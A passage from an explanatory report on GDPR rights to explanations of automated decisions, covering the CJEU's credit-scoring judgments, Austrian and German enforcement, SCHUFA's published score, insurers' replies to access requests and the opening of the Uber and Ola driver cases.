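The most serious gap in the judgment concerns false explanations. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the explanation was true. Richard de la Tour said the information should be complete enough for her to verify it and to see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

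The Court did not adopt this. It replied that CK can use her general right of access to her personal data to check whether they are correct. That would let her discover that the agency had the wrong address for her, but not that it had described a calculation it never performed, which is what the Vienna court suspected.

| What the expert asked for | Advocate General | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Data used for the score | Required | Required |
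| Formula | Not required; the company may volunteer it with an explanation | A complex formula is not enough by itself |
| Value of each factor | The person must understand how the company weighted the information | Not specified |
| Intervals | Not specified | Not specified, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result |
| Comparison scores | Anonymised examples could help | Not specified; disputed data about other people go to the authority or court |

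The Court's restraint has some merit. Few people could audit a credit model even if they had the formula and a hundred comparison cases, whereas a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs and employ someone who understands it. But this protects people only if the authority investigates and someone enforces its orders. In CK's case, neither the authority's order nor a final court ruling had been enough to get her an explanation.

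The judgment is also vague enough for lawyers to disagree about what it requires. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), a law firm's note from the following month, told companies that they must provide "detailed information on the data and formulas". This goes too far as a general rule, since the Court expressly relied on the regulators' statement that a company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. A company that followed the firm's advice literally might send the kind of formula that the Court found inadequate. The mistake is understandable, because the Vienna court had asked whether CK was entitled to seven listed items, and the CJEU did not go through the list.

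### After the judgment

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves its application to the national court, so CK's case went back to Vienna. No later ruling in her case seems to be public, so it is unclear whether she received an explanation or whether the agency has paid any daily penalty.

Another complainant, whose complaint dated from December 2018, did get a ruling. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that on 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that a credit agency had given inadequate information about its automated decisions. The agency is probably the one in CK's case, because both went through a merger on 29 September 2021.

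On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned agencies to expect a high standard. A blanket description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the answer had to deal with the individual case. Agencies that invoked trade secrets would have to show them to the authority, and those that failed to answer properly or to cooperate could face fines.

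#### The energy customer with a score of 403

The authority applied this standard in September 2025 in a case against the credit agency KSV1870. A service provider had tried to sign a man up with an energy supplier in October 2023. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. According to his complaint, his score was 403. The supplier later indicated in a letter that it automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more. After he complained, KSV1870 reviewed the score by hand and improved it.

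The CJEU's suggestion is ideal for this case, because the man needed to know what would have changed his score by four points. KSV1870 instead sent him a list of variables that could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. It regarded the calculation as a trade secret. When the authority asked whether it wanted to add anything in light of the new judgment, KSV1870 replied that the cases were different and that its explanation was already precise.

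The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) disagreed and gave KSV1870 four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The agency had to disclose:

- which specific data about the man it had used, and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation
- how important each input was and how it influenced the result
- how the score could affect whether he got, kept or lost a contract

All of this had to be understandable to an average person. The order is much more useful to a company than the CJEU's general wording. It covers the influence of each input, which the CJEU had not specified, but does not require the company to disclose the scoring formula or any comparison scores.

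The energy supplier had argued that it made no decision covered by Article 22 and therefore owed no explanation. When it wrote to the man about the reasons, it mostly referred him to KSV1870's information. The authority ordered the supplier to meet the same requirements as the agency.

The authority nevertheless allowed the supplier to keep deciding automatically, because it accepted that automation was necessary for the contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and spending half an hour checking each by hand would have taken 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 could not use that argument because it had no contract with the man. The authority therefore prohibited it from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions without his consent.

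#### A mobile operator's new statement

Some companies now publish much more than CK's agency told her. Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung* (26 January 2026) explains how the Austrian mobile operator checks new customers' credit. Nothing indicates that Magenta is the operator that refused CK, but its customers face the same kind of check.

Magenta acknowledges that the check is an automated decision under Article 22. It sends the applicant's details to the credit agency CRIF, which returns several scores and a recommendation. One score, from 0 to 100, reflects only payment problems such as unpaid claims and insolvency. Another, usually from 250 to 700 for private contracts, also depends on age, sex, name and address. A score of 250 indicates insolvency, and scores above 650 are very rare. Income and wealth do not affect the scores.

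Magenta also uses a machine-learning model to estimate the risk that the customer will not pay, and applies different thresholds depending on whether the contract includes a phone that she pays off over time. The outcome is green for acceptance, yellow for a manual check or red for refusal. Even this is a better explanation than "equal weighting", because an applicant can learn from it that moving house may change her score, or that she might pass if she took a contract without a phone.

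But the statement is the same for everyone. It omits the thresholds and weights, and Magenta says the exact calculation is CRIF's trade secret. A rejected applicant could not tell from it whether her address or an old debt was responsible. The statement is unusually informative as an advance notice, but as a reply to an access request it would almost certainly fall short of the authority's circular, because it does not deal with the applicant's own case.

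#### No explanation without a decision

Austria's highest administrative court has taken a narrower view of who can demand an explanation. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of a man who had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021. The lower court had found that a mail-order company looked up his score in 2019 and could automatically refuse customers certain payment methods. It had not established that the company made such a decision about him, or what effect this had, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the possibility of such a decision was not enough.

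This follows from reading Article 15(1)(h) as granting a right only when there is an automated decision under Article 22. The CJEU did not have to decide that point, since CK had clearly been refused a contract. The words "at least in those cases" could support a wider duty, but the Austrian court now regards its narrower reading as settled.

The result is awkward for people who do not know that a score affected them. CK and the energy customer both knew a company had refused them because of their credit rating. A shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice may not realise there was a decision. She should ask the shop first, because it knows what it did with the score, and keep any message that mentions a credit check.

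German judges have taken a similar approach to Article 22 itself. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) saw no basis for an injunction against scoring if the claimant had not shown that a decision rested largely on the score.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has limited the content of explanations too. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court distinguished a person's score from the general statistical figures that an agency feeds into the calculation, and sided with the agency. Magenta warns its customers that CRIF's general statistics can change their scores even if their own data stay the same. If a score falls for that reason, an explanation that covers only the customer's data will leave out the cause.

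The same court has at least made it harder for companies to end a case with a late and partial answer. In December 2025, a company argued that there was nothing left to decide because it had supplemented its explanation. The data protection authority replied that the explanation was still incomplete. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) held that it could not dismiss the case as moot without first examining what Article 15(1)(h) required.

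The CJEU will probably have to consider credit scoring again soon. In *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (December 2025), Kellner and Legath reported on a new request for a preliminary ruling about automated credit checks under Article 22.

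## SCHUFA: when a score is a decision, and a score people can recompute

Before the CJEU ruled on what Dun & Bradstreet owed CK, it ruled on whether a credit agency that only calculates a score makes a decision at all. The German case concerned SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. In 2026 SCHUFA replaced the kind of score it had refused to explain with one that people can calculate themselves.

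### The loan and the missing explanation

In the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it treated the elements of the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sends information to its contractual partners, who make the actual decisions.

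If that was right, OQ had no way to get the score explained. The lender would have to explain the logic involved, but a lender generally doesn't know how a bureau arrived at a score. The bureau knows, but it wouldn't have to explain because it hadn't made the decision. The Court called this "a lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

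OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. SCHUFA objected that it had told her enough and had already erased the score, but the Court still answered the question.

### How a calculation becomes a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 it may include a "measure". The Court found the term broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for whether a score affects people significantly, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

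The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. On this reasoning, a bureau can't avoid Article 22 by pointing to a loan officer at the bank. Even if the officer reads every file, refusing nearly everyone with a low score means that a calculation made without human involvement still determined the outcome.

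The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, as the data protection authorities do. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. A bureau normally has no contract with the borrower, which leaves explicit consent or a national law. The only German candidate was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that section 31 qualified, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how bureaus produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

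### When an app sends its score to another company

The ruling applies well beyond credit bureaus. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score for someone else.

Suppose a firm uses phone location data to score how often people's homes are empty, and sells the scores to home insurers. One insurer declines nearly every applicant above a certain score. The firm then makes an automated decision whenever it scores one of that insurer's applicants, and it must explain how it calculated the score from the applicant's location data. The insurer must explain how it used the score, including its cut-off. An applicant who wants both explanations should send an access request to each company.

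If the firm is only the insurer's processor, the insurer owes her the entire explanation. The insurer should make sure its contract with the firm gives it access to the details of the calculation, because it can't explain the calculation without them.

If another insurer used the same score as one of fifteen factors, and it changed the premium by a few euros, the firm would probably not be making a decision about that insurer's applicants. The firm's duty to explain therefore depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

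The Court did not say how much a recipient must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. As a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The best evidence of such reliance is a written rule, such as the Austrian energy supplier's cut-off. Without one, a court could look at how many people with low scores the recipient accepted anyway, how often its staff departed from the score, and what else they considered. A refusal within a minute also strongly suggests that the recipient relied heavily on the score.

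A scoring firm's customers have nearly all of this evidence, so the firm should ask them how they use its scores before it tells anyone that it made no decision.

### What happened in Germany afterwards

According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met its conditions. No ruling on these points appears to be public. Claimants may have to prove the score's determining role themselves, as in the Munich injunction case, which is hard to do from outside.

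Lawmakers took almost three years to replace section 31. The first attempt, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2024), lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. CRIF, a rival credit agency, had called parts of that draft contrary to EU law in a lobbying entry, *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). Parliament eventually added a section 37a to a consumer credit law, which took effect on 20 November 2026.

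Section 37a, as printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), permits automated decisions based on scores but restricts the data behind them. Nobody may calculate such a score from special categories of data, age, sex, name, social network data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or address data. On request, the company that produced the score must tell the person:

- which of her data and which criteria it used
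- how it weighted the criteria that influence the score most
- how much the particular score can predict
- which scores it has produced about her, and who received them

The company must keep this information for a year, so it can no longer answer someone like OQ by saying it has erased a recent score. She also gets the safeguards of Article 22(3), including a decision by a human. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report behind the section, clarifies that these rights apply against each company for the decisions it took itself, which fits the CJEU's division of responsibility. The same law gives lenders separate duties after they refuse a loan.

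The third item on the list is new and could be very useful. The committee suggests that a company could state a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who pay. A coefficient of 0 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. But the coefficient describes a model's performance across everyone it scores, so a student with two entries on file could not use it to judge whether her own score is reliable. The committee also wants companies to compare a person's score with those of other parts of the population, which should help the student more.

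The right to a human decision may mean little in practice. The committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year across roughly a dozen companies and allowed 15 minutes for each, including fetching the data and drafting a reply. A reviewer would find it difficult to reconsider a case properly in that time.

Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, had other objections to the section. It criticised the ban on address data for having no exceptions and thought the draft failed to create legal certainty. In the committee, the AfD objected that applicants would consent to the use of barred data to get better terms. Section 37a leaves the GDPR's consent exception in place, but its list of barred data contains no exception for consent, so the courts may have to decide whether consent would permit the use of that data.

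### The score with twelve criteria

The new score was already eight months old when section 37a took effect. The trade association BIIA gives its launch date as 17 March 2026. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria, and the total lies between 100 and 999. It has published the points on its website, with a page for each criterion. Seven of them work as follows:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
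|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100: default recently settled | 264: none |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0: three or more | 117: none |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0: four or more | 99: none or one |
| Time at current address | 0: up to seven months | 94: 20 years |
| Oldest credit card | 0: under six months | 81: 15 years |
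| Oldest bank contract | 0: under three months | 69: 20 years |
| Status of instalment loans | 0: loan still open, or ended badly | 19: loan repaid as agreed |

Expatica, a website for foreigners living in Germany, gives the maximum for three more: 66 points for recent instalment loans, 61 for the longest remaining loan term and 36 for credit lines. That leaves 93 points for the last two, which are a mortgage or guarantee and an identity check.

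People can see their score in a SCHUFA account or through bonify, a partner service. The account also includes a tool that explains the score and gives access to the data SCHUFA stores. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that users see the underlying criteria as well as the result. More than 900,000 new users had registered with the two services by 20 April, a little over 1% of the people in SCHUFA's files. BIIA says the data in the account is updated quarterly, so a score that someone checks just before applying for a loan may be out of date.

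#### A first credit card

When a customer who has had a current account for years gets her first credit card and makes no other applications, two criteria change. SCHUFA counts the bank's enquiry and the new card only once if they fall within 28 days of each other.

| | Enquiries and new contracts | Oldest credit card | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | 117 | 24 | 141 |
| Just after she gets the card | 82 | 0 | 82 |
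| After six months | 82 | 14 | 96 |
| After just over a year | 117 | 23 | 140 |
| After five years | 117 | 59 | 176 |

Getting the card lowers her score by 59 points at first. After a year her score is only one point below where it started, and later the card helps her score. If a phone company turns her down in the second month because of her score, she can see what lowered it and how long she would have to wait. If her account shows an application she never made, she knows what to dispute and that it is worth at least 35 points.

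#### Compared with the old scores

SCHUFA's previous generation of scores dated from 2016 and used percentages. SCHUFA sold companies six versions for different industries, such as banking and telecommunications, while consumers saw a separate "basic score". *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA, says that SCHUFA used to draw on about 250 data points. For the older industry scores, SCHUFA lists only the types of data used, such as previous payment defaults and credit utilisation, without saying how many points or percent each is worth.

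SCHUFA says it also halved the weight of enquiries, from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. The published points support the new figure, since the two criteria for enquiries account for 216 of 999 points.

The new tables contain the kind of information that SCHUFA withheld from OQ as a trade secret. They also let a person put her own data into the formula and check whether it produces the score the company received, which CK could never do. That check would make it hard for an agency to describe a calculation it had never performed without being found out.

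### What people still cannot recompute

This works only if the company used the new score. SCHUFA says around 25% of companies have switched from its industry scores, including only eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about half of all companies, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to change, so SCHUFA is allowing the old scores until the end of 2028. Until then, someone could add up a good score in her account and still fail a check based on an industry score she has never seen. After a refusal, her first question should be which score the company used.

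SCHUFA calculates no score for people with an unpaid default and only tells the enquiring company that a default exists. Once they have paid, they get 100 points for the payment default criterion, 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA says that an enquiry by a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but its page on payment defaults doesn't give the number of points.

The sum also doesn't explain why SCHUFA chose these points. Someone with no credit card gets 24 points, while someone with a new one gets none. SCHUFA reasons that there is no credit risk without a card, and that only time can show whether a cardholder is responsible. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the difference is 24 points and not 10. To judge that, a customer would need to know how often people in each group default, and SCHUFA's page doesn't include those figures. She can check the addition,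 but she has to trust SCHUFA on the weights and, at least until it answers requests under section 37a, on the score's overall accuracy.

### Complaints about the new score

vzbv analysed cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers had picked out particularly striking ones, so they can't show how common such problems are. They do show that publishing a formula doesn't prevent confusion. Several people found that their rating had dropped on the switch to the new score although nothing in their finances had changed. Some who asked for reasons got only general information.

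One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts had a score of 695, below the top band, which starts at 776 according to Expatica. The report does not include his points for each criterion, but the tables suggest how he could score this low, since none of the twelve criteria measures savings. A person with no credit card gets 57 points fewer than someone who has had one for 15 years, and a recent move can lower a score by up to 94 points.

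Another man disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. He said SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for a registration certificate and sent it in, and that it did not tell him where the date came from. He may have known exactly how many points were at stake, but that did not get the date corrected.

#### Gaming the score

People can also use the published points to raise their scores without becoming any more likely to pay. Someone who applies for three current accounts within four weeks gets 82 points for that criterion, because SCHUFA counts the applications as one. If she spreads them over a year, she gets no points. SCHUFA itself advises people to make such applications within a limited period, to take one large loan rather than several small ones, and to choose products they can keep for a long time.

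This can do only limited damage to the score's accuracy, because people cannot quickly meet criteria such as having held a credit card for 15 years. The greater harm may be to people who give up a better deal to protect their score. Some told vzbv that they felt forced to consider their score before switching providers. A customer who closes her only bank account after ten years and opens a cheaper one could lose 84 points once SCHUFA stops counting the old contract: 49 for its age and 35 for the new application. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for changes of contract. A single enquiry from outside banking takes off no points, so a customer who switches only her phone contract has little reason to worry.

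#### Age and address

A 22-year-old complained to an advice centre in Saxony that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks. The tables support his complaint, because even if he had got an overdraft and a credit card on his eighteenth birthday and used both perfectly, he would be at least 68 points short of the maximum for those two criteria. Section 37a now bars the use of age, but not the length of a credit history, which is inevitably short for young people. SCHUFA can reply that a long record of paying on time is informative. The law requires SCHUFA to show that its data are relevant to the prediction, but relevant data can still put a whole age group at a disadvantage.

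The criterion most at risk is time at the current address. One person in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA justifies the criterion with statistics showing that people who have moved recently are more likely to get into payment difficulties. Someone who moves after 20 years loses 94 points, nearly as many as the 112 someone still loses for a default settled two years ago. SCHUFA deletes the settled default after three years, but the person who moved would need 20 years at the new address to regain all the points.

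It is unclear whether SCHUFA may still use this criterion. Section 37a bans the use of address data without exception, and a literal reading includes the date someone moved in. But the committee justified the ban by citing the risk of discrimination and did not mention length of residence, so SCHUFA could argue that the ban covers only where people live. If a court disagrees, SCHUFA will have to remove the criterion and recalculate the score.

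## Home-insurance customers who asked how their premium was set

People in SCHUFA's files can now look up their points and add them together, but home-insurance customers usually have to ask their insurer how it set their premium. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in five countries got 26 customers to ask.

*An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020) covered seven insurers that held 90–95% of the Swedish home-insurance market. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) added Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland and analysed all the replies together. The researchers chose home insurance because many companies sell similar policies and because it rarely involves sensitive data, which made volunteers more willing to share their insurers' replies. The research fund of Länsförsäkringar,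 a Swedish insurance group, supported two of the researchers.

### The request and the wait

The volunteers wrote to their own home insurers and, citing Article 15(1)(h), asked how their premiums were set. They said the article should apply if pricing was automated and based on personal data, and that they would accept either formulas or a description in words.

The researchers recruited colleagues and acquaintances, and the Polish organisation Panoptykon helped them find volunteers in Poland. Only one customer wrote to each insurer, because several identical letters might have alerted the company to the study.

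| Country | Insurers asked | Share of the market | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7 | 90–95% | 2 hours to 2.5 months |
| Denmark | 5 | 68% | 6 to 22 days |
| Finland | 4 | 72% | 4, 9 and 23 days; one did not reply |
| Netherlands | 4 | 45% | 4 to 44 days |
| Poland | 6 | 40–45% | Three within a month, two late, one did not reply |

Dexe and colleagues concluded that only three insurers had clearly broken the rule against undue delay, two by not replying and the Swedish one by taking two and a half months. This seems lenient, since one Dutch reply took 44 days and two Polish replies were one and two weeks late. Franke (2021), in *Transparenta algoritmer i försäkringsbranschen*, was stricter about the Swedish replies. He argued that an insurer should answer such a simple question promptly and justify any delay of more than a few working days, so even a reply that took nearly a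 month was probably too slow.

### What the insurers disclosed

The researchers sorted the pricing information into eleven categories, such as address, age, living area and claims history. For each reply, they recorded which categories the insurer mentioned and whether it explained how it used them. They also noted other content, such as contact details, the legal basis and claims of business confidentiality. Nobody on the team could read all five languages, so the researchers in each country coded the replies from that country. Small differences between countries may therefore come from differences in coding.

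Of the 24 insurers that replied, 21 mentioned at least one of the eleven categories, and a typical reply covered four or five. Only four insurers explained how they used any of them. One Swedish insurer mentioned all eleven, and it was the only one in Sweden to mention the deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) or the limit on what the insurer pays out. As Franke points out, any serious home-insurance price has to depend on both, so the other six Swedish lists were almost certainly incomplete.

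Two Danish insurers gave the most useful answers. Both told the customer which of her data they had used and the exact price reductions applied to her premium. One listed entries such as "Number of people: 2, Roofing material: hard roof", which would let her spot a mistake immediately. It didn't explain the rest of the calculation. The other described how the risk of floods and burglaries in an area could affect the price.

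A Polish insurer gave one of the worst answers. It named none of the factors behind the customer's premium, telling her that the premium followed the current tariff and that "The details of the tariff are an insurance secrecy."

Most replies fell between these. In one that the researchers considered representative, a Swedish insurer wrote that it used "all the data we have access to", gave five examples, explained why sharing risks benefits everyone, and refused to disclose its formulas. Three of the four Dutch insurers and nearly all the Polish ones also invoked confidentiality. A Danish insurer cited Article 22(1) as the basis for its trade secrets, although that provision doesn't mention them.

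Dexe and colleagues suggest a charitable reading, that a few examples may be enough to satisfy customers because they already know roughly how insurance works. The researchers doubt that this would work as a legal defence, and it isn't very convincing in practice either. Most people can guess that their address affects the price, and they ask because they want to know how much it affects their own premium.

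Complex technology is a weak excuse for not explaining premiums, at least in Sweden. Franke reports that Swedish insurers were not yet using AI in their core business, so most of them were probably declining to explain fairly conventional tariffs.

#### Two customers of the same insurer

The researchers had only one customer per company, so they could not tell whether an insurer would give everyone the same answer. In spring 2021, another research team observed twelve German customers as they sent requests to eleven household insurers. Two of the customers happened to have the same insurer, which sent one a list of factors and the other a description of the whole calculation.

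The other German answers varied just as much. One insurer listed all the information it had used and gave the weights as percentages. Another sent a consent form for advertising. A third did not reply. When the customer phoned after two months, he learned that no employee read emails sent to the address the insurer gave for data protection requests.

#### Since the 2025 judgment

All these customers wrote to their insurers years before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, so their experiences do not show how insurers answer today. Most newer research on access requests concerns other sectors. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025), for example, covers major online services. No study seems to have repeated the insurance requests since the judgment.

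Insurers had warning that their answers might need to change. Clyde & Co's *ECJ Ruling on Automated Decision-Making and Data Subject Access* (2025), a law firm's note from the following month, told them that the judgment had substantial practical implications. If a premium is an automated decision under Article 22, insurers can no longer just cite trade secrecy, but several insurers in the study denied that it was one.

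### How an insurer builds a premium

Insurers begin with past claims. According to the industry's *Q&As on the use of big data in insurance*, they analyse past events statistically to estimate how likely similar events are in future. If one household in 50 reports a burglary each year and the average payout is €3,000, burglary cover costs the insurer an average of €60 per household a year, before expenses and profit.

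The insurer then adjusts this amount using rating factors, which are characteristics associated with higher or lower claims, such as location or the size of the home. The German insurer with two customers in the study explained its calculation to one of them. It set a contribution for each insured risk based on her tariff zone, added up the contributions, multiplied the total by her living area, subtracted any discounts and added tax.

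With invented figures, two identical flats of 70 square metres might compare like this:

| | City zone | Rural zone |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary, per square metre | €0.90 | €0.30 |
| Fire and water damage, per square metre | €0.90 | €0.90 |
| Total for 70 square metres | €126.00 | €84.00 |
| After a 10% discount for no claims | €113.40 | €75.60 |

The insurer could tell the city customer that her location adds €37.80 a year before tax, and that her claims record saves her €12.60. She could check both figures with a calculator. She could also see whether the insurer had recorded the wrong size for her flat, since every extra square metre would cost her €1.62.

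The city rate for burglary cover, €0.90 per square metre, is harder to explain. The insurer derived it from other people's claims and may reasonably want to keep its analysis of those claims from competitors. But the customer doesn't need that analysis to understand how her own details affected the price.

Some tariffs are hard to break down into an amount for each factor. In a machine-learning model, an extra square metre might add more to the price in one street than in another, or more for a young customer than for an old one. The insurer then could not give a customer a single amount per square metre. An insurer may also charge two customers with the same risk different prices because one is less likely to switch insurers. Supervisors call this differential pricing, and an explanation that covers only risk would leave it out.

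Explaining prices to individuals is feasible. *Automated decision making*, a page for customers of the British insurer Admiral, refers them to a dedicated team that helps explain the reasoning behind the company's price calculations.

### Whether a quote is a decision under Article 22

A Finnish insurer told a customer that pricing is "not a decision, but an offer". That argument has become much weaker since the *SCHUFA* judgment, because if calculating a credit score can be a decision, calculating a premium probably can be too. The customer had also already accepted the offer and was paying the price. The insurer did acknowledge that it made automated decisions about claims and about whether to insure people.

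Other insurers said that people were involved in setting premiums. Another Finnish insurer said an officer took part in the calculation and made the final decision, and a Polish one called its system's role "auxiliary". Dexe and colleagues did not check how the insurers worked, but if these accounts were true, Article 22 did not apply. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and appears to escape the prohibition. Routine approval by an officer would not be enough to avoid Article 22, and an insurer whose app shows a quote within seconds can hardly claim that an officer decided it.

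That leaves the harder question of whether a price affects someone "similarly significantly" to a legal effect.

#### The case against

A customer who dislikes a quote can decline it and get another. In most cases she would lose a few minutes or pay slightly more than her neighbour. If effects this small counted as significant, Article 22 would also cover many personalised discounts in online shops, which seem much less serious than the refusals of credit and jobs that the GDPR gives as examples.

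Insurers also defend their freedom to set prices. The *Resolution of comments table* (2023) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, collects responses to its consultation on differential pricing. In one, the French insurer Macif argued that competition freely determines the prices of most goods and services in Europe, and opposed illegitimate interference by regulators. This objection to price controls doesn't apply to explanations, because an insurer can explain a price without lowering it.

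According to Financial Institutions News, EIOPA's earlier study of motor and health insurance found a risk that the more detailed assessments used in data-driven pricing would exclude high-risk customers, but no evidence that this had happened yet.

#### The case for

Competition helps much less when all insurers use the same information. The seven Swedish insurers covered nearly the whole market, and six of them mentioned the customer's address. Someone whose street floods every few years may therefore get a high quote from all of them. She may have to accept one if her mortgage lender requires insurance. *Big data and AI in insurances* (2020), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, warned that increasingly personalised offers could lead to financial exclusion.

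The strongest reason for including at least some prices is that an insurer can get rid of a customer without refusing her, for example by quoting €5,000 for a flat that would normally cost €150 to insure. If only refusals counted, insurers could avoid explaining them by quoting absurd prices instead.

The regulators accepted that prohibitive prices can be significant. They also thought the same processing could affect people differently, as IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making* reported when the guidelines were still a draft. Their example was online gambling adverts, which most people can ignore but which could push someone in financial difficulty further into debt. By the same reasoning, an extra €300 a year might be significant for a pensioner on a low income but not for her wealthy neighbour. An insurer often can't tell which is which, so the safest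 approach is to explain the price to both.

#### Where this leaves an ordinary quote

No court or data protection authority seems to have decided whether an ordinary home-insurance quote falls under Article 22. The Austrian credit cases concerned actual or possible refusals. A customer who bought the policy at a higher price would find it harder to prove that a decision had affected her than someone with no policy.

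Some firms' notices leave customers to work out whether the safeguards for automated decisions apply to their premiums. In *Automated decision making*, the British home-insurance firm Uinsure acknowledges that automated systems set premiums. It promises safeguards where such decisions are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, but does not say whether its premiums meet those conditions.

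An automated refusal very probably affects a customer significantly enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, as does a price that leaves someone without affordable cover. A forty-euro difference in premium probably doesn't. In cases between these, an insurer would be unwise to assume that Article 22 doesn't apply.

### What an insurer owes if Article 22 does not apply

An insurer must answer a customer's access request even if Article 22 doesn't apply. It must give her a copy of her personal data and explain why it uses the data, who receives them and where it got any that she didn't supply. According to the regulators' guidelines, the insurer must include the data used to build a profile of her, the profile itself and the segments in which it has placed her.

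The city customer could therefore learn her tariff zone and the living area the insurer had recorded. If the insurer used data from her phone to estimate how often her flat was empty, it would have to give her that estimate too. She could also have any mistakes in this information corrected. She might not learn the amount per square metre, because that is part of the tariff and not obviously information about her.

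It is less clear whether the customer can also demand information about the logic involved. Dexe and colleagues found that the language versions of Article 15(1)(h) differ on this. They thought the English and Dutch texts favoured a duty limited to decisions under Article 22. The Finnish version refers to such decisions as examples "among other things", and the Swedish and Polish versions also suggest a broader duty. All the official language versions are equally authoritative. Recital 63 supports the broader reading, because it refers to the logic involved in "any automatic personal data processing", but Austria's highest administrative court has adopted the narrower one.

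Some insurers explain their prices even when they think the law doesn't require it. A Danish insurer denied making automated decisions, but it explained how it used four of the eleven factors, more than any other company in the study. Dexe and colleagues point out that if the insurers were right about their obligations, even their vague replies went further than the law required.

The volunteers asked only about pricing and suggested that the article applied if pricing was automated, so an insurer could easily disclose less by denying that it was. A customer writing today would do better to also ask for all the personal data used for her premium, any scores or segments derived from them, and their sources. The insurer has to provide these whether or not its quote counts as a decision.

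## Uber and Ola: drivers who demanded the reasons behind app decisions

Ride-hailing apps use software to select which rides to offer a driver and calculate what each one pays. The software can also lock a driver out if it detects possible fraud. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, a competitor whose parent company is in Bangalore, went to court to find out how these automated decisions were made. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in three judgments.

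The drivers came from the UK, apart from one in Portugal. They sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters and Ola has a subsidiary. They had support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers wanted the data partly so they could organise and bargain with the companies.

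The drivers had done much worse before the Amsterdam District Court in March 2021. Their main success there was an order that Ola explain the logic behind its automatic deductions from drivers' earnings for rides it considered invalid. No Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). But the district court thought that matching drivers with passengers, building earnings profiles and detecting possible fraud did not affect drivers significantly enough to give them this right.

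### What the software did

The appeal court disagreed with nearly all of this. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring their probability of fraud and deactivating their accounts. Worker Info Exchange's statement on the rulings, kept in the AI Incident Database, also includes Ola's earnings profiles.

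| Process | Data and use | Solely automated, with significant effects? | What the company had to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
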